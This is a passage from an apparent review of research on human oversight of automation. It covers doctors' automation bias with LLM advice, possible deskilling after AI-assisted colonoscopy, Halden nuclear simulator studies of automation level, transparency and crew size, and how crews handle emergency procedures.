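The evidence for warnings is better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI worked through six cases, three of them with planted errors in the advice. Half the doctors saw only the advice. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating of the advice with a green-to-red traffic light. The doctors shown these warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

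Three language models from different families produced the ratings behind the traffic light, so the doctors had a second opinion as well as a warning. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the light from that of the general accuracy figure. The planted errors may also make the method look more effective than it is, because they were inserted into sound advice and another model has a good chance of disagreeing with them. If all the models make the same mistake, the light may be green when the advice is wrong.

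General warnings can have some effect without a second opinion. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified tissue samples for invented diseases with the help of a biased AI. Warnings reduced how much participants adopted the AI's bias. Using invented diseases kept prior knowledge from affecting the results, but it also meant that participants had little relevant expertise, so the effect on doctors could be larger or smaller.

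Explanations have been less successful. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work on 20 cases without help or with one of three kinds of advice from a language model: a diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no help. The other two kinds produced no clear improvement.

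Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors, but their figures for wrong advice do not fit this conclusion well. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the model's answer 30.4 per cent of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 30.6 per cent with the standard output, which had little or no explanation, and 80.0 per cent with the list of five. The model was wrong in at most seven of the 20 cases in any format, and not always the same ones, so this comparison depends heavily on which cases those were. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80 per cent of cases against 75 per cent for the diagnosis alone, so better advice explains part of the benefit. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for this.

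*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* cites another randomised experiment, in which a systematically biased model made clinicians less accurate and explanations did not fully restore their accuracy. An explanation helps the reader catch an error if they can check it against something independent, such as the scan. But a fluent explanation or a relevant-looking citation can make a wrong answer more convincing, as apparently happened with the dermatology doctors.

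*Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports experiments in which physicians struggled to learn from treatment results that contradicted an AI's suggestions. This gives reason to doubt that doctors would learn from experience which advice to distrust. The researchers did not say whether the AI had been tested, and they suspect that participants assumed it had been. That assumption would be reasonable in a hospital, which makes the result more worrying.

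### Whether people lose skill

None of these experiments lasted long enough to test Bainbridge's claim that skill fades without use. The best-known recent evidence for this claim comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. After that, the AI was on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction.

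Before they started using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months after they had become used to it, the rate was 22.4 per cent in the 648 examinations they did without it. The difference of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years' experience.

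The study had no comparison centres that went without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. For example, Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, against 795 in the earlier one. The waiting-list patients may have differed in ways that the records do not capture. Busier doctors may also have spent less time looking, but the study has no data on this.

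The results with AI switched on make an outside cause more likely. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations. That is also lower than the 28.4 per cent found before AI arrived, although the difference could be chance. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that this kind of AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points. If the patients and working conditions had stayed the same, doctors using AI should have exceeded the earlier rate, unless a loss of skill cancelled the benefit.

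Chance probably played some part as well. The two centres with the highest detection rates before AI was introduced had the largest falls, and an unusually high result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one even if nothing has changed. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination was almost unchanged.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors did not necessarily lose any skill. They may have paid less attention on days without AI because they had grown used to its help, and attention could recover much faster than skill. Budzyń and colleagues dismiss the possibility that the doctors had simply changed over time, because the skills of such experienced people were unlikely to change much in a few months. This is a good argument, but it also counts against rapid skill loss from AI.

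A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found no such decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, reports that the researchers followed doctors at one centre for three years, with more than 4,700 matched examinations. Their detection without AI did not get worse after the system was introduced, and doctors who started with high detection rates improved. This study was also observational, and the research team included developers of the AI system. The editorial also says the Polish decline was largest among less experienced doctors, but all the Polish doctors were experienced.

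A stronger test would randomly assign some centres to use AI and others to wait, and later have doctors in both groups work without it. Some of the centres could then switch the AI off permanently. A quick recovery in detection would suggest that doctors had been paying less attention, while a recovery only after practice would suggest that they had lost skill. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people who supervise AI agents will also lose the abilities they need for the job, partly because they get into the habit of approving requests, but it presents no new measurements.

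### From planted faults to rare ones

In almost all these experiments, things went wrong far more often than they do at work. The last row of the table describes the imaginary plant used earlier to illustrate Bainbridge's argument.

| Setting | How often something needed catching |
|---|---|
| Mackworth's dial | 24 times an hour |
| The more reliable constant automation of 1993 | 12 times an hour |
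| Mammograms after the first ten | 12 suggestions in 40 |
| Flawed advice in the Pakistani trial | 3 cases in 6 |
| Illustrative plant | Once in 10,000 hours |

Experiments with frequent faults probably make people look better at monitoring than they are. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered pictures for a tool. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. A doctor who gets three bad recommendations from an AI in an hour may likewise become suspicious, while a doctor whose AI has been right for months has little reason to be.

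Other differences favor professionals. A student has no stake in the simulated flight and may have learned the task that morning. Professionals know their equipment, are accountable for the result and often have a colleague or a separate alarm to catch what they miss. The mammogram experiment partly supports this, since experience reduced the damage from wrong suggestions, but considerable damage remained. Nobody knows whether these advantages outweigh the effect of rarity, and the answer may differ between a control room with several people and an office with one.

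Short experiments with students are much better at showing cause and effect. The 1993 volunteers all did the same task and were randomly assigned to automation with constant or varying reliability, so varying the reliability very probably did improve their monitoring. This is good reason to expect that automation with constant reliability will make people less attentive in other settings too. However, the 33 per cent detection rate is specific to that task and those faults, so an engineer should not use it in a safety calculation for a power station.

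Testing how people respond to an unexpected fault takes many participants because each person can be surprised only once. If 24 people each met one such fault and 8 missed it, the estimated miss rate would be 33 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 18 to 53 per cent. Giving each person more faults narrows the interval, but participants know after the first one that the automation can fail.

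## Simulator studies of automation and crew size with licensed operators

Reactor operators are hard to study in large numbers because there are few licensed crews and they are needed at their plants. The Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway, closely studies small numbers of operators from working reactors. Its laboratory has full-scope simulators with computer-based control rooms.

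Experts on the plant write each scenario and decide beforehand what a good crew should do. The crew then works much as it would at its own plant, following procedures while dealing with other problems. Researchers time the crew's responses and score its actions against the experts' list. They also ask the operators about their workload and test their situation awareness with questions, either while the simulator is frozen or after the scenario ends. Where possible, every crew works under every condition, because the studies have few crews and the differences between crews may be much larger than the effect of a change in automation.

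### A stuck valve at four degrees of automation

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, used the most debated Halden experiment to test whether the lumberjack effect holds for licensed crews. In their 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, they date the experiment to 2002 and describe their own work as a reanalysis.

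Eight three-person crews used a computerised procedure system, which shows the steps of a procedure on a screen and can carry out some of them. They worked at four levels of automation, one manual and three in which the computer did progressively more.

Each scenario began with a routine test of the pressure relief system that took about half an hour. The crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves and checked that every relief valve had closed. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open, and the computer could not go on to the next step. The operators could stop the leak by closing a block valve, the remedy that the crew at Three Mile Island took more than two hours to find.

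A new disturbance, such as a leak in the turbine hall or a failed cooling pump, then brought the relief system into use again. Finally the reactor shut down automatically, which exposed the stuck valve once more. Each time, the crew needed to close the block valve quickly to keep the reactor from cooling too fast and losing water. The four versions of the scenario had different stuck valves and disturbances, and the researchers randomly assigned them to the four degrees of automation.

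| Measure | Change as automation increased | Lumberjack prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Time to respond to the fault | None detected | Slower |
| Score for handling the fault | None detected | Worse |
| Workload | None detected | Lower |
| Situation awareness | Better | Worse |
| Operators' ratings of out-of-the-loop difficulty | More difficulty | More difficulty, though the two sides dispute whether the effect covers ratings |

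The awareness score came from the IPAQ questionnaire. After each scenario, operators rated how important eight plant measurements had been, and the researchers counted how often their ratings agreed with the experts'. A test for a steady rise in the score across the four degrees of automation gave a p-value of 0.01. A more general test for any difference among the four gave 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

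Even those figures may be slightly too favorable. The degrees of freedom in the slides suggest that the analysis counted about 22 operators as separate cases. But three people in one crew see the same events and talk about them, so their answers are probably not independent.

In their own ratings, however, the operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty as the computer took over more of the procedure (p < 0.01).

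### Three other searches for the effect

A French experiment from about the same time also varied the automation of procedures, using the electricity company EDF's simulator. Routine work became more efficient with more automation (p = 0.014), as the lumberjack effect predicts. The experiment found no effect on fault handling, situation awareness or workload.

This is weak evidence that there was no effect. The degrees of freedom in Jamieson and Skraaning's slides imply three degrees of automation and, if each participant worked at all three, only six participants. They worked alone and did not have to use the computerised procedures. The slides call them licensed operators in one place and "mostly engineers" in another. The original report concluded that the experiment needed more sensitive and valid measures.

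In 2009, researchers at Halden looked for the out-of-the-loop problem more directly. Automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50 per cent power and did basic monitoring, and the operators helped when something failed. They had never worked with automation that ran a whole plant, so the researchers expected them to lose track of it.

An expert watched each crew and pressed a button whenever the crew seemed out of the loop. The researchers also picked out unusually low scores for awareness and performance, then checked these moments against video, simulator logs and interviews. They identified 17 probable out-of-the-loop events. The slides also show a count of 127, apparently the moments when the crew turned out to be in the loop. Plant experts then examined the 17 events, and Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.

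That result is surprising for a crew new to such powerful automation. But the search had no comparison group working manually, and it relied on experts to recognise lapses from the outside. An operator who has lost track of the plant looks much like one who is monitoring it, unless something requires a response.

For a 1998 experiment, three experts sorted six realistic scenarios by how much automation they involved. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the sorting from records of what the plant's automatic devices had done. They tried counting the devices' actions, adding up how long the devices were active, and subtracting the work that operators did by hand. Different formulas ranked the scenarios differently, and a scenario could be classified in almost any way depending on the formula.

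This does not undermine the experiment with the stuck valve, because the four settings of a procedure system are easier to rank by degree of automation than whole plants are. It does make the lumberjack effect harder to apply to a real control room, where dozens of automatic devices start and stop without anyone changing a setting. A designer can't use the effect to choose between two control rooms without knowing which is more automated.

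### The objections and the replies

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, raised five objections to the stuck-valve study in 2020. All four authors had a stake in the matter because they had worked on the lumberjack effect, which Christopher Wickens helped to introduce. In 2024 Mica Endsley, who had run the 1995 experiment on navigating a car journey, accepted four of the objections and added her own.

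In the experiment the plant failed, but the procedure system never gave wrong advice or hid a fault. Wickens and colleagues base their objection on this difference, arguing that a system that helps crews manage faults, and keeps working, might well improve their handling of a stuck valve. Endsley rejected the objection, replying that the failure was typical of many real ones. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), in which Skraaning and Jamieson set out their classification of automation failures, attributes this kind of confusion to how little researchers have written about which failures make a suitable test.

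As Endsley says, automation often fails because it meets a situation it can't handle. But when a procedure cannot move to its next step, the crew has a fairly strong sign that something is wrong. The 737 MAX crews faced automation that kept taking the wrong action, and the Halden result is weak evidence about that kind of failure.

Wickens and colleagues also doubt that the questionnaire measured situation awareness. An operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. They add that the score partly reflects general knowledge of the plant. General knowledge alone cannot explain the result, because the same operators, with the same general knowledge, worked at all four degrees of automation. The operators did seem to improve, but perhaps in judging what was important rather than in knowing the plant's current state.

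Endsley was concerned that operators answered at the end of the scenario, when they might have worked out what they had failed to understand at first. The two researchers replied that the valve problem recurred throughout, so operators had it constantly in mind. Recurrence makes forgetting less likely, but it doesn't show what the crew understood in the first minute. The researchers also explained that Halden had developed the questionnaire as a cheaper substitute for tracking operators' eye movements, and that eye tracking had correlated moderately with an established test of awareness. That correlation supports the eye tracking, but the questionnaire needs its own evidence.

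The ratings are the study's best evidence for the lumberjack effect, and Wickens and colleagues complain that Jamieson and Skraaning played them down. The reply is that operators may dislike unfamiliar automation or tell researchers what they seem to want to hear. Both are possible, but the awareness score also comes from a questionnaire, so it is hard to justify relying on one measure and dismissing the other. Operators may also have had more difficulty and made up for it with extra effort, in which case both results are correct.

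The small number of crews is a more serious problem. With eight crews, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the average change is about 1.16 times the standard deviation of the individual crews' changes. Suppose more automation slows some crews and speeds up others, and these changes have a standard deviation of 60 seconds. The experiment would often miss an average delay of less than 70 seconds. A delay of that size could be important if a relief valve were stuck open.

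In their response, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios. They again found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70), and they calculated a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect. These results make a large loss much less likely. But the 94 per cent figure depends on the size of effect they assumed, and if the extra data came from the same eight crews, they add little information about how other crews would behave.

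The fifth and last objection is that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test for a trade-off between it and performance after a failure. This is true, but it matters less than it seems, because designers worry about the predicted loss of performance after a failure, and the experiment could test for that loss without data on routine work.

Endsley added that crews would have expected a fault after the first scenario, since every version had a stuck valve. The researchers answered that the solution never became routine. Some crews discovered the block valve, some forgot to use it again in the next scenario, and others never solved the problem. These results show that the task stayed difficult, but crews could still have expected the fault, and surprise is central to the out-of-the-loop problem.

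Her criticism was mistaken on two points. She thought the overlapping confidence intervals for awareness cast doubt on the differences, but such intervals include variation between operators, which is removed when operators are compared with themselves. She also wrote that crews had no competing tasks, but they were handling a plant disturbance and a reactor shutdown along with the valve.

The two sides also disagree about other professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning had pointed out that most of the correlations were zero in the four experiments of the Onnasch meta-analysis that did not use students. But a zero in that analysis may represent an effect that was too small to reach statistical significance. Endsley noted that one of the four experiments had six participants and another had three in each condition. A third tested 20 air traffic controllers. All three showed some sign of worse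 performance with more automation when things went wrong, with p-values of 0.16, 0.07 and 0.14. Together, these results are not strong evidence of an effect, but they support one more than three zeros would suggest.

She also cited a published list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, attributing 58 per cent of them to pilots being out of the loop or having poor situation awareness. The list shows that professionals can suffer from the problem but, like other accident statistics, it cannot establish that the problem becomes more common as automation increases.

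Part of the dispute is over whether the lumberjack effect is a general rule or a tendency. Endsley treats it as a tendency, which a few contrary experiments can't refute. The two researchers reply that its supporters have stated it as a general rule for all automation, and that experienced crews in realistic settings are a large exception. If the effect is only a tendency, designers need to know how strong it is and what strengthens it, and the rankings in the meta-analysis do not provide this.

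Jamieson and Skraaning have therefore made a good case against treating results from students as established for control rooms, but they have not shown that licensed crews are immune. Their best experiment indicates that a large loss is unlikely when a procedure system stops because of a plant fault. It does not rule out a moderate loss, or a large one when the automation itself does something wrong.

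### Making the automation's activity visible

People who investigate automation surprises often recommend displays that show what the automation is doing. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments on such displays with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator.

Two of the experiments dealt with small automatic devices spread around the plant, such as controllers that hold a temperature or pressure steady, programs that start a group of components in order, and interlocks that block an unsafe action. A hidden interlock can easily mislead an operator. For example, if an interlock keeps a pump from starting, the operator may suspect that the pump is broken. Crews benefited when the displays showed what these devices were doing.

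In the remaining experiment, automation took over carrying out procedures and had its own displays showing its activity, but the benefit did not appear. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about assuming that visibility helps with automation that acts more like an agent. One possible reason is that an interlock's state fits in a small symbol beside the pump it controls, while an operator has to stop and read to learn what an agent has done, what it plans and why. But the displays may also have been poorly chosen, and one unsuccessful experiment can't show which explanation is right.

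These results also bear on the dispute about the stuck valve. The Halden laboratory did find benefits from visible automation, so its methods can detect at least some effects of design. If it had never found any effect, critics could fairly conclude that its methods were too insensitive.

The word for this principle, transparency, can be misleading because it has two opposite meanings, as Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) point out in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*. Human factors researchers use it for automation whose workings the operator can see. In fields such as network design, a transparent system is one that people don't notice is there. Skraaning and colleagues use correspondence between Boeing's developers and the regulator as evidence that MCAS was meant to be transparent in the second sense. Pilots were supposed to feel that they were simply flying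 the aircraft, and this worked until a sensor failed.

They also reviewed tests of a prominent model for designing visible automation, which other researchers had developed for military computer agents. The model predicts that people will perform better and understand more as the agent reveals more about its reasoning. Performance improved as predicted only some of the time. Of the two experiments that reported on situation awareness, one found small benefits for some predictions and the other found none. The displays also differed so much between experiments, even within the laboratory that produced the model, that a failure could be due to the model or to how researchers applied it.

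### Normal and minimum crews

A company that automates more of a plant usually hopes to employ fewer people. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a report for the NRC, cite an estimate that labour makes up well over half of a nuclear plant's operating and maintenance costs. They add that designers of small reactors plan to save money by employing fewer staff, and that the NRC told Congress in 2012 that this might be a safety issue.

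In the United States, federal rule 10 CFR 50.54(m) sets the minimum number of licensed operators. A site with one operating reactor must have two senior operators and two reactor operators on each shift. A senior operator must be in the control room whenever the reactor is running, and a licensed person must be at the controls. The required numbers come from a table based on how many reactors and control rooms the site has, regardless of how the reactors work.

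The NRC and Halden tested whether advanced reactors could be run with fewer operators. *A Study of Control Room Staffing Levels for Advanced Reactors* (Hallbert, Sebok and Morisseau, 2000) reports on eight crews from the Loviisa plant in Finland. Four crews worked in a conventional control room at Loviisa, and four worked at Halden in a compact, computerised room with more automation and with safety systems that rely on natural forces such as gravity. Both rooms ran on a simulation of the Loviisa plant.

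A normal crew had four people. The minimum crew had three in the conventional room and two in the advanced one, where one operator also acted as supervisor. Each crew went through five accidents lasting between one and two and a half hours. Three were fairly easy to recognise and could be handled by following procedures: a burst steam generator tube, a total loss of feedwater and a loss of outside power. The other two had misleading or hidden symptoms, or made the right procedure hard to reach in time. The researchers froze the simulator at intervals to test situation awareness, which is closer to what Wickens and colleagues later wanted. Sebok co-wrote both papers.

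In the conventional room, the normal crews performed better than the minimum crews. In the advanced room, the crews of two performed better than the crews of four and received the best ratings of all. Situation awareness followed the same pattern. Hallbert and colleagues attribute this to the design of the rooms, since the conventional room gave four people enough to do and the compact advanced room was built for fewer.

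Across both control rooms, minimum crews completed the critical tasks about as well as normal crews. Most of the extra work fell on the supervisor. Minimum crews did less well at cooling the plant down and stabilising it afterwards, and the researchers think they dropped tasks that seemed less urgent. Dropping such tasks can cause problems, as it did at Robinson in 2010, where the minimum crew may not have seen watching the readings and restarting a battery charger as critical.

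The study is good evidence that the right crew size depends on the control room, but it is not enough to establish a particular number. If the researchers divided the crews evenly, only two crews worked in each combination of room and crew size, so one very good pair of operators could account for much of the result in the advanced room. The two rooms also differed in automation, displays, layout and safety systems, so it is impossible to tell from the results which of these let two people manage. Operators in the advanced room reported a higher workload, which they attributed partly to unfamiliar automation, and practice might have reduced it.

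### Staffing new reactors

The American staffing table covers sites with up to three reactors. NuScale Power, which designs small reactors, planned to run as many as twelve from one control room. At the single-reactor rate, twelve would need 48 licensed people on every shift, and small reactors could hardly make money with crews that large. The company first proposed six licensed operators for the whole plant and later three.

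NuScale tested both plans in a simulator of its control room, with crews handling faults in several reactors at once. In 2021 the NRC accepted the crew of three and the removal of the separate shift technical advisor. The argument relies heavily on the reactors' design, which is meant to let them shut down and stay cool without operator action. A crew that misses a fault in such a plant should have much more time to find it, and may not need to find it to prevent an accident.

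Trials like these are narrower in scope than the experiment with the Loviisa crews. They test whether a crew of a given size can do the required tasks in time, and a company can pass them without learning how much better a larger crew would have done. They also cover only the faults that the company and the regulator thought of. A fault that affects all twelve reactors in an unfamiliar way would be the hardest test for three people and the hardest to write in advance.

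Part 53, a set of licensing rules for new kinds of reactor that the NRC proposed in October 2024, would apply the same reasoning more widely. A company would submit its own staffing plan instead of following the table, and would support the plan with analysis and tests of how people perform in its control room. Plants that need no human action to stay safe could use operators with a simpler form of licence. Letting each company propose its own staffing fits the Loviisa results better than a fixed number does, but it would also make the regulator more dependent on the quality of each company's trials, which may involve very few crews.

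Remote operation is a larger step and would need an exemption, because the existing rule requires licensed operators on the site and at the controls. The most plausible candidates are very small reactors that need no prompt human action, because losing the connection would interrupt supervision without endangering the plant. None of the experiments above tested a remote crew, or a crew without colleagues on site to open a stuck valve by hand, as operators did to restore feedwater at Davis-Besse in 1985.

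## Simulator and field studies of procedures, communication and training

Control room crews handle serious faults by working through written emergency procedures. Until 1979 these were mostly event-based, so a crew had to identify the accident before it could choose a procedure.

### Why plants rewrote their emergency procedures

Before the Three Mile Island accident, utilities had planned and trained for single failures, such as one ruptured tube in a steam generator, according to *Cognitive Skill Training for Nuclear Power Plant Operational Decision Making* (Mumaw, Swatzler and colleagues, 1994). The accident involved a series of failures and mistakes, and it exposed two weaknesses in event-based procedures. A crew that misjudged an accident could correctly follow the wrong procedure. A crew facing two faults at once might have no right procedure to follow, because nobody can write one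 for every combination, and just twenty single faults make 190 possible pairs.

After the accident, the NRC required plant owners to analyse accidents involving several failures and rewrite their procedures. The new procedures focus on a few conditions, such as having enough water and somewhere for heat to go, because a reactor core stays safe as long as they hold. A crew can check those conditions on its instruments without knowing what has broken.

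Crews still diagnose accidents. At plants with Westinghouse reactors, the procedures lead the crew to a specific response where possible, because it is usually quicker and does less damage than a general one. The crew also makes separate checks on the safety of the core in case it is following the wrong procedure.

### A ruptured steam generator tube

A steam generator contains thousands of thin tubes. Reactor water flows through them at about 2,235 pounds per square inch and boils the water outside them, which is at roughly 1,000. If a tube ruptures, radioactive water flows into the steam system, which leads out of the containment building. Pressure in the reactor falls until the protection system shuts the reactor down and starts emergency injection.

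The crew begins with the procedure that follows any shutdown or emergency injection. Operators first check from memory that the reactor has shut down, the turbine has stopped, the emergency equipment has electric power and injection has started. The supervisor then reads the steps aloud. The left column gives each action and its expected result, and the right column gives instructions for when that result does not appear. After confirming that other automatic equipment has started, the crew reaches the diagnostic steps.

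| Question | Signs on the instruments | Where the crew goes if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is a steam generator losing steam or feedwater through a break? | Its pressure is falling out of control | Procedure for a broken steam or feedwater line |
| Has a tube ruptured? | Radiation in the steam system | Procedure for a ruptured tube |
| Is the reactor leaking into the containment building? | Radiation, pressure or water level is rising in the building | Procedure for a loss of reactor coolant |

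In the tube rupture procedure, the crew first finds the damaged steam generator, usually by noticing that its water level is rising unexpectedly. They close its steam valve and, once water covers the tubes, stop feeding it. Next they cool the reactor by releasing steam from the undamaged steam generators, and then lower the reactor's pressure until it matches the pressure in the damaged generator. Cooling has to come first, or the reactor water could boil as its pressure falls. When the pressures match, water stops flowing through the break. The crew also has to stop emergency injection, which would otherwise raise the pressure and push more water through. If this takes too long, the damaged steam generator may fill up and release radioactive water outside.

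Meanwhile, the shift technical advisor works through six short decision diagrams, which can be followed even if nobody has recognised the ruptured tube. They check whether the nuclear reaction has stopped, the core is being cooled, the steam generators can remove heat, the reactor vessel is at risk from cold water under pressure, the containment is holding, and the reactor has the right amount of water. Each diagram ends in a colour, and red means the crew must leave its current procedure and immediately restore the function that diagram checks.

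The diagnostic steps can contain mistakes. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, recorded a crew at a plant where the radiation check was reversed. High radiation appeared in the left-hand column as the expected result, so a crew that found none had to follow the right-hand column to the tube rupture procedure. The supervisor saw that this made no sense, got the shift supervisor's approval and ignored the instruction. The plant later corrected the check.

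### Accidents that the procedures did not fit

Roth and colleagues examined whether crews with such detailed procedures still need to understand what is happening. They designed two accidents that the procedures did not fully cover and ran different versions of them at two plants, with up to 11 crews from each plant. The crews had four or five members and were attending regular requalification training. Some were working shift crews, and others were made up of office staff who had kept their licences. The researchers analysed videos of 38 runs, looking for actions the crews took that no procedure step required.

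| Accident | Runs | What the crew had to work out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak outside containment, first plant | 11 | Where the water was going | 8 crews traced all the symptoms to one leak |
| Leak outside containment, second plant | 9 | How reactor water was reaching two other systems | 7 linked the two systems, and 5 identified the damaged part, one of them after an instructor told them |
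| Loss of feedwater, first plant | 8 | That a relief valve was leaking | 5 identified the leak |
| Loss of feedwater, second plant | 10 | The same, and which steps no longer applied | 3 closed the block valve before a leak could develop, and 5 of the other 7 suspected a leak |

In the first accident, reactor water leaked into a low-pressure system that normally cools the core after a shutdown. A relief valve in that system sent some of the water to a tank inside the containment building. When the tank burst, radiation alarms came on in the containment building, as they would in an ordinary leak. At the first plant, a pipe in the low-pressure system then broke in a neighbouring building.

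The procedure for an ordinary leak required the crews to "identify and isolate the leakage" but gave no instructions for doing so. Five of the 11 crews had noticed an early alarm for high pressure in the low-pressure system. All five then checked that system's instruments, and four identified the problem early. Of the six crews that missed the alarm, four identified the problem only after an instructor, playing an operator elsewhere in the plant, phoned them with information about it.

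One of the remaining two crews worked it out without that help. They knew water was reaching the tank, so they used the plant drawings to list everything that could feed it. They suspected the seals of the main coolant pumps and closed the valves there, but the pressure kept falling. Then the technical advisor found the missed alarm on a printout, and another operator suggested how water could be flowing backwards into the low-pressure system. The other crew never found the problem.

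At the second plant, the crews had a procedure for leaks outside containment, but the researchers timed the accident so that most crews could not reach it. The step that led to it required a check for radiation in the neighbouring building. In eight of the nine runs, the crew either passed that step before any radiation appeared or never came to it, and under the rules they had no reason to go back. Five crews realised that they weren't dealing with an ordinary leak because the reactor was losing pressure quickly while conditions inside the containment building had barely changed.

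Two other crews at the second plant had to work out where the procedures were leading them. One got stuck in a loop. Its reactor pressure was rising slightly, so the crew followed the procedure and turned off some pumps. The pressure then fell, which sent them back to the beginning, where they had to turn the pumps on again. The technical advisor noticed the loop and suggested leaving a pump off to get past the step. An expert on the procedures later said it would have been better to turn the pumps back on and skip the instruction to stop them.

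### A leak hidden by another fault

The second accident began with a loss of all feedwater, so the steam generators could not remove heat. The procedure required the crew to block the automatic signal for emergency injection and briefly open a relief valve to lower the reactor's pressure. The valve then leaked, although its indicator showed it as closed. The steps for restoring feedwater did not cover this leak.

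At first the pressure and water level in the pressurizer fell, which the crews expected because water shrinks as it cools. Later the level rose while the pressure kept falling, which steam escaping from the top of the pressurizer could explain but cooling could not.

One crew at the first plant saw the level rise and immediately began asking what kind of leak would produce this pattern. About five minutes later they closed the block valve, and the tank catching the steam did not burst. Another crew saw the same readings and dealt with each separately. They noticed the full pressurizer, the burst tank and the falling water level in the reactor, and suggested that a failed pump seal had caused one of the later alarms. Sixteen minutes after the level first caused concern, the supervisor said there was something they couldn't account for, but that restoring feedwater was more important.

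The crews had a printed caution that they might have to start emergency injection by hand "if conditions degrade". Injection would have helped the reactor, but it could have delayed the return of feedwater. Most crews at the first plant did not realise that the caution let them use their own judgement. In the debriefing, six of the eight said they had to wait until the plant reached a specific limit. One such limit was a reactor vessel only 40 per cent full, by which time the risk to the core would have been higher.

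After the crews at the second plant recovered feedwater, they were required by the rules to return to the procedure they had been using before they lost feedwater. One of its steps would have closed the valves they were now using to feed the steam generators. All eight crews that reached this step skipped it.

A later step called for emergency injection because the pressure was low. All seven crews that reached it decided not to inject because they believed their own cooling of the plant had lowered the pressure. Five were right, but in the other two runs the relief valve was still leaking and the crews should have injected. Another crew followed a similar instruction and started injection although its plant had no leak.

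These results bear on whether crews should follow procedures strictly or adapt them. If all seven crews had followed the step, five would have started injection needlessly and risked losing feedwater again. But the two mistaken crews had considered the readings and found an explanation that fitted nearly everything they could see, so carelessness alone does not explain their error.

### What the better crews did

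The better crews looked for a single cause that would explain all the symptoms. They also checked what they saw against what they expected to see, so a missing symptom could be as informative as an alarm. Before taking a step that was not in the procedure, they usually asked whether they could reverse it and whether the plant needed the equipment they were about to shut off.

Having several people think about the problem helped. During the leak at the first plant, three crews replaced a poor explanation with a better one, and each time a different person proposed the better one. At the second plant, one shift supervisor noticed that the tank had burst but never told the others. His crew found the problem in the low-pressure system late and never isolated the second leak.

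Roth and colleagues also compared two ways of dividing the work. In some crews, one group looked for the leak while the other continued with the procedure. These crews began cooling the plant after an average of 33 minutes, compared with 52 minutes for crews that alternated between the two jobs. Some of this difference probably comes from the accidents, because four of the six crews that split up were at the first plant and seven of the ten that alternated were at the second, where the accident was more complicated. But crews that split up were also faster within each plant, by 8 minutes at the first and 24 at the second.

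The weakest crew in each accident also received lower ratings for communication, coordination and adaptability, but this is weak evidence that those skills improve results. One researcher gave all the ratings, after preparing the transcripts that showed how each crew had done. The adaptability rating also depended partly on how quickly crews detected the main symptoms, which was part of the performance it was supposed to explain.

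The researchers estimated that about 10 per cent of crews had difficulty, counting one crew in each accident, but their tables suggest a higher rate for some tasks. Three of the eight crews at the first plant missed the leaking relief valve (38 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 14 to 69 per cent). These figures do not apply to accidents in general, because the researchers chose these accidents to challenge the procedures.

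In the procedures' defence, crews that followed them without understanding the fault would eventually have reached steps that protected the core, as Roth and colleagues accept. But the plant would have been in a much worse condition by then, with less margin if something else failed. Rewriting the procedures would solve some of the problems, such as the step that told crews to find a leak without saying how. The timing problem would be harder to solve, since the right procedure existed but the symptom appeared a few minutes after the crew had passed the question about it.

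### Spoken orders and single steps

In three-way communication, an operator repeats a spoken order and the supervisor confirms the repetition. If the operator misheard one order in 100 and the supervisor caught nine out of ten wrong repetitions, the operator would act on a misheard order once in every 1,000 orders. These numbers are illustrative, and few experiments have compared control room crews with and without the routine.

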